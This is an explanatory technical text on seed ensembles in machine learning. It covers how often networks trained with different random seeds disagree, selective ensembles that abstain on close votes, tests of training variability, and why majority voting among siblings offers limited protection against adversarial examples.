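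The table doesn't include agreement on ordinary photographs. In a related experiment by Nanda and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-18 was 95.0% accurate and a robust one 80.4%. If the disagreement rate equals the error rate for both kinds of network, ordinary siblings would disagree on about 5% of test images and robust siblings on about 20%. Adversarial training could then make siblings more alike on inverted images and less alike on real ones, as it did for different architectures. Measuring this would take two robust networks and an ordinary test set.

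### What an analyst can learn from one robust network

An analyst studying one robust network can reasonably expect other robust networks to respond to many of the same visible features, such as the fins and texture of a fish. Predicting another network's label for a particular image is much riskier. Among the most robust ImageNet1k networks, VGG-16 was 56.8% accurate and Wide ResNet-50-4 was 69.7% accurate, so they must disagree on at least 12.9% of images.

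The findings may not extend to ordinary networks either. When Nanda and colleagues inverted images from a robust ResNet-18, an ordinary one predicted the same class for 55.5% of them. When they inverted images from the ordinary network, the robust one predicted the same class for 14.0%, not far above the 10% expected by chance with ten classes. An ordinary network therefore often uses the features that matter to a robust one, but it also depends on patterns that hardly affect the robust network.

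How alike two networks are also depends on which kind of adversarial training each received. Nanda and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training and with two variants, TRADES and MART, and all three reached similar accuracy on clean and attacked images. The standard and TRADES networks shared many invariances, but pairs that included MART scored about 0.5, roughly half the score of two standard adversarially trained networks with different seeds. An auditor who trains a stand-in for a robust network should copy the training method as well as the architecture, and compare the two networks' predictions on ordinary images before relying on the stand-in.

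## Seed ensembles in practice: auditing predictions and defending against attacks

When a bank or hospital retrains its classifier, some people may get a different answer even though nothing about them has changed. An auditor can look for such cases in advance by training siblings of the deployed network, which differ from it only in their random seed, and checking whether they give the same answer. Engineers also use siblings as a defence, letting several networks vote in the hope that an adversarial example that fools one will not fool the others. This defence works best if the siblings fail on different inputs, unlike the audit, which works best if they behave alike.

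### Voting with the option to abstain

A close vote among networks trained with different seeds is unreliable. If 11 of 20 networks label an image a coat and 9 label it a shirt, another 20 could easily reverse the result. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, proposed an ensemble that gives no answer in such cases. It counts the networks' votes for the two most popular classes and calculates how likely a split at least this uneven would be if each of those votes were a fair coin toss. The ensemble returns the leading class if this probability is at most α and abstains otherwise.

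With α = 0.05 and only two classes receiving votes, the winning class needs 9 votes out of 10, 12 out of 15 or 15 out of 20. Five networks can never produce an answer, because even a unanimous vote gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, which is above α.

The guarantee is that, for every input, the ensemble has at most probability α of returning a class other than the one that the largest share of all possible seeds would predict. Two separately trained ensembles therefore give different outputs on at most 2(α + β) of inputs, where β is the average abstention rate. This bound counts an abstention by only one of them as a difference.

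Two ensembles return opposite classes much less often than this limit allows. If the seeds split evenly between two classes on an image, an ensemble of 20 returns each class about 2.1% of the time and abstains otherwise, so two ensembles return opposite classes in 2 × 0.021², or 0.09%, of cases.

Black and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets with α = 0.05. They used convolutional networks for the two image datasets, a small LeNet for pictures of clothing and a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet for microscope images of bowel tissue. They used fully connected networks for the other five, which contain financial, census and medical records. The table gives percentages of test inputs.

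| Dataset | Type of network | Some single networks disagreed | 10 networks abstained | 20 networks abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | Convolutional | 6.1 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| Bowel tissue | Convolutional | 3.7 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Census income | Fully connected | 8.7 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Taiwanese credit | Fully connected | 8.2 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Warfarin doses | Fully connected | 9.8 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
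| Seizure recordings | Fully connected | 6.0 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| German credit | Fully connected | 57.0 | 29.1 | 16.5 |

No two ensembles of ten or more networks contradicted each other on any test input. The paper also reports zero contradictions for ensembles of five, but those ensembles abstained every time.

A stable answer can still be wrong. On Fashion MNIST, the ensemble of 20 classified 90.2% of all images correctly, abstained on 3.6%, and misclassified the other 6.2%. An ordinary vote was right on 92.0%, so about half of the abstentions withheld a correct answer.

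The guarantee also doesn't limit how often a single retrained network would differ from the majority, though an auditor might want such a limit. If 15 of 20 siblings agree, a 95% interval for the share of all seeds that agree runs from 51% to 91%, so a newly trained network could disagree almost half the time. An auditor would need 59 siblings, all in agreement, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of seeds would differ.

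Networks trained with different seeds can also agree on a label while depending on different pixels. Black and colleagues prove that any two-class classifier has a counterpart that gives every input the same label but has unrelated gradients everywhere except in an arbitrarily thin strip along the boundary. They also compared input-gradient maps from real networks, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical maps. Two LeNets with different seeds scored 0.25 for the same clothing picture, lower than the 0.50 for two different pictures in a single LeNet. The ResNet-50 networks were far more alike, scoring 0.82 for the same tissue image, probably in large part because they all started from the same pre-trained weights. Since many attacks follow the input gradient, agreement on labels is poor evidence that the same attack would work on both networks.

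### Comparing a network's outputs with its siblings'

An auditor may also want to know whether the deployed network is typical of its training recipe. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test of this for two-class networks. For each test image, the method subtracts one class score from the other. The sign of the difference gives the prediction, and its size shows how decisive the prediction is. The method then compares the distribution of these differences over all test images with the average distribution for the siblings.

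The standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, but with thousands of images it rejects networks that differ only trivially. The researchers therefore measure the smallest share of the network's outputs they must discard before the rest match the siblings' distribution within a set tolerance. They also call this share α, but it is unrelated to the threshold above. A value of 0.2 means that they must discard a fifth of the outputs.

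Among nine small convolutional networks trained to tell vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10, α ranged from 0.002 to 0.201, while accuracy ranged only from 91.1% to 91.8%. The network with the lowest α disagreed with an ensemble of its siblings on 297 of 8,000 test images, and the one with the highest α disagreed on 425, although their accuracies were within 0.1 points of each other. α can therefore identify an unusual network when accuracy does not. Among five fine-tuned vision transformers, all about 99.2% accurate, α ranged from 0.004 to 0.118.

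But α is a poor guide to a network's answers on particular images. Two of the nine convolutional networks disagreed with the ensemble on almost the same number of images, 371 and 376, yet their α values were 0.024 and 0.134. This is because the test compares whole distributions. Suppose one network gives image A a score difference of +2 and image B a difference of −2, and another does the reverse. Their distributions are identical, so α is 0, but they disagree on both images. Even the network with an α of 0.002 disagreed with each of the other networks on an average of 472 images, or nearly 6%.

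The experiments are more useful for choosing the size of an ensemble. Ensembles of three networks disagreed with an ensemble of 800 on 191 images on average, compared with 63 for ensembles of 30 and 29 for ensembles of 200. All the 30-network ensembles had an α of at most 0.05, but only 77% of the three-network ensembles did. Banerjee and colleagues recommend training at least 30 seeds.

### Ensemble margin and local variability

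Thirty training runs may cost too much. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, tried to predict how much siblings disagree about an input from a handful of networks, or even one. Their score for an input x is

c(x) = |f̄(x) − ½| − average of |fₖ(x) − fₖ(vⱼ)|

Here fₖ(x) is the probability that network k gives to the positive class, and f̄(x) is the average over M networks. The points v₁ to v_S lie in random directions at a fixed small distance σ from x, and the second average runs over all the networks and points. The first term is the ensemble margin, the distance of the average probability from 0.5. The second is the local prediction variability, which measures how much the networks' outputs change on average when the input changes slightly. If the average probability is 0.9 and the average change is 0.05,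 the score is 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35.

The paper's main theorem shows that a small ensemble can estimate the score of a much larger population, namely all networks whose error is within a chosen tolerance of a good reference network. If the population's score at x is at least β, the small ensemble's score is at least β − ε₁ with a probability of at least

1 − 2exp(−Mε₁²/8ε₂²) − 2exp(−Sε₁²/8η²σ²) − 2exp(−Mε₁²/8η²σ²)

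The theorem assumes that no network's output at x differs from the population average by more than ε₂, and that each output changes near x at a rate of at most η. The guarantee is conservative, as the researchers acknowledge. If ε₂ and ησ are both 0.05, guaranteeing the tolerance of ε₁ = 0.01 used in their experiments with 95% probability would require about 880 networks, even with unlimited perturbed inputs.

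The theorem assumes that the siblings' outputs are close together and does not derive their agreement from stability around an input. When β is larger than ε₂, that assumption already rules out any disagreement about the class. Local stability alone could not guarantee agreement, because one network might output 0.95 everywhere near x and another 0.05, in which case both would be stable but they would disagree.

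The link is therefore empirical, and the evidence for it doesn't include convolutional networks. Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to recognise paraphrases and to classify film reviews. They also fine-tuned a larger language model, T0, on bank and census tables with each row written out as text. For each task and model, they kept 100 networks that started from the same pre-trained weights but had different seeds. The table shows, for BERT, the strength of the rank correlation between each measure and how often pairs of the 100 networks disagreed.

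| Measure | Paraphrases, 1 network | Paraphrases, 10 networks | Reviews, 1 network | Reviews, 10 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Margin only | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Local variability only | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

How much a single network's output varies around an input indicates how much networks trained with other seeds will disagree about that input. But the network's margin is a slightly better guide and requires no perturbed inputs, and combining the two adds very little. The correlations between these scores and disagreement may be a little too high, because the scores came from networks among the 100 whose disagreement the researchers measured.

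The score does not always reflect disagreement within the ensemble. Suppose five networks all output 0.8. They all predict the positive class, with a margin of 0.3. If four networks output 1 and the fifth outputs 0, the margin is again 0.3, but four of the ten pairs of networks disagree. With equal local variability, both ensembles get the same score, although counting the votes would distinguish them.

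Images pose a further problem because the random perturbations barely move an image towards the decision boundary. A convolutional network's output could stay almost constant under them even if an adversarial perturbation of the same length would make it misclassify the image.

The researchers also used low scores to flag answers for human review. In the paraphrase task with BERT, a single network flagged about 21% of the sentence pairs and let through wrong answers on 6.8%. Ten networks flagged 31% and let through 2.9%, while all 100 flagged 38% and let through 1.7%. The paper calls the extra reviewing moderate, but about two thirds of the answers the full ensemble flagged were already correct. The comparison also slightly favours reviewing by the full ensemble, because the researchers lowered the threshold by 0.01 for the smaller ensembles.

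### Majority votes and replacement networks as a defence

For a defence, disagreement between siblings is an advantage. Suppose five networks vote and an attack fools each one with probability 0.3. If they fail independently, the probability that it fools at least three is

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.163

or about 16%. If they always fail together, the vote fails 30% of the time, just like a single network.

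If the networks fail independently, adding more of them to the vote quickly lowers its failure rate, to 5% with 15 networks and 1.7% with 25. If an attack fools each of n networks with probability q below one half, the probability that it fools the majority is at most exp(−2n(½ − q)²), which falls exponentially with n. If q is above one half, voting makes the attack more likely to succeed. At q = 0.6, the attack defeats a five-network vote 68% of the time.

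Voting helps less when the networks' failures are correlated. Suppose that in half of all cases the five networks fail or succeed together, and in the other half they fail independently. The vote then fails in 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 16.3%, or 23%, of cases. Adding networks reduces only the independent part, so the failure rate cannot fall below 15%. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* argues for ensembles on the grounds that a single attack is less likely to affect all the members if they differ enough.

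The same paper examines another defence, replacing a network after an attack. On any set of attacked inputs, the error rates of the old and new models can differ by no more than the rate at which they disagree on those inputs. If an attack makes the old network wrong on 98% of images and the replacement disagrees with it on 5%, the replacement is still wrong on at least 93%. For linear models, an attack of length η on one model lowers the other's margin by η‖w‖cos θ, where w is the other model's weights and θ is the angle between the two weight vectors. If the replacement's boundary is parallel to the old one, the attack therefore lowers its margin by the full η‖w‖, even if its boundary lies somewhat farther away.

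In experiments with sparse decision trees, the trees whose ordinary predictions differed most from the attacked tree's tended to be the most accurate on the attacked data. These trees came from a search through many near-optimal models, which can find more varied models than changing the seed would. More varied collections of trees also made the training data easier to reconstruct, so an organisation that discloses many models for an audit may reveal more about the people in its records.

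The transfer rates that Ravikumar and colleagues measured between ResNet-18 networks trained with different seeds limit how well a majority vote can defend against attacks. Suppose an attacker fools one of five such networks, and the example then fools each of the other four at the average measured rate. For the smallest successful changes, that rate was 3.9%, so an average of 0.156 of the other four would fail. The majority is wrong only if at least two of them fail, which can happen at most 0.156/2, or about 8%, of the time, however correlated the failures are. For changes of up to 8 levels per pixel, the rate was 89.9%, and the majority would be wrong at least 86% of the time. The vote would stop most attacks that use the smallest changes, but an attacker could defeat it by making larger ones.

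An attacker who has all five networks could also design a single change to fool them all. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* argues that attacking many diverse models at once takes a lot of computation and may sometimes be impossible, but its experiments on this used decision trees. For convolutional networks, the attacker can follow the gradient of the ensemble's average output, which takes about five times as much computation per step as attacking one network.

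### Larger networks bring similar gains

Seed ensembles are usually more accurate than their members. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), Abe, Buchanan and colleagues tested whether diversity also provides special protection against changes in the dataset, such as newly collected images or images with added blur or fog. They trained five seeds each of ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, and compared ensembles of these networks with a large collection of single networks.

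The ensembles did better than their own members on the changed images, but no better than would be expected of a single network that performed as well on ordinary images. A larger network could therefore provide the same benefit. Ensembles and larger networks also improved predictions on many of the same images. The researchers replaced one ResNet-18 with either an ensemble or a wider network and measured how much the predicted probabilities improved for each CIFAR-10 image. The two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81.

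Abe and colleagues also tested the idea that siblings disagree more on unfamiliar images because their shared training data no longer constrains them. They measured uncertainty as U = 1 − Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the probability given to class i. The ensemble's uncertainty equals the average uncertainty of its members plus the variance between their predictions, summed over classes. For example, if one network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives both 0.5, their average uncertainty is 0.34 and the variance is 0.08. The ensemble's probabilities are then 0.7 and 0.3, and its uncertainty is 0.42.

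Siblings' predictions varied more on the changed images than on ordinary ones. But when the individual networks were equally uncertain, the variance was almost the same for both kinds of image. Disagreement between siblings was therefore little help in detecting unfamiliar data beyond what each network's own uncertainty already provided. This fits the later finding in language models that one network's margin is a good guide to how much siblings disagree.

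These results weaken the case for seed diversity as a general source of robustness, but they don't establish that a larger network would resist attacks as well as an ensemble, because the tests did not use adversarial attacks. An auditor still needs sibling networks trained with different seeds to measure how often retraining changes an answer, because a larger network would give its own answers, which would also vary between seeds.

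### Why good predictors make poor defenders

The tension between the two uses follows from the per-input probability p(x), here the share of seeds that an altered image x fools. If the image was designed without using the voting networks, each of them fails on it independently with probability p(x). Across a set of images, their failures are correlated because p(x) varies between images. In each row of the table, an attack fools 30% of siblings on average. The first results column gives how often an auditor who knows p(x) would wrongly predict whether the image fools a particular sibling.

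| How vulnerability varies between images | Wrong predictions (%) | Pairs of siblings that react differently (%) | Five-network vote fails (%) | 25-network vote fails (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every image fools 30% of siblings | 30 | 42 | 16 | 1.7 |
| A quarter of images fool 90%, the rest 10% | 10 | 18 | 25 | 25 |
| 30% of images fool every sibling, the rest none | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The better networks trained with different seeds predict one another, the less a majority vote among them protects against attacks. A vote among very many networks fails on exactly the images where p(x), the probability that a network with a random seed fails on image x, is above one half. Voting can therefore correct the occasional failures of individual networks, but not a weakness that most seeds share.

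Katzir and Elovici's CIFAR-10 results seem close to the last row. Each example fooled 36% of siblings on average, and the outcome differed between two siblings on only about 6% of examples. The failure rate of a vote among many siblings can differ from a single network's by at most 6 percentage points, so the vote would still fail on at least 30% of the examples.

The abstention rule doesn't solve this problem. A selective ensemble of 20 networks abstains if an attack fools 10 of them, but if the attack makes 18 choose the same wrong class, the ensemble returns that class with a p-value of 0.0004. A retrained ensemble would probably return the same wrong class.
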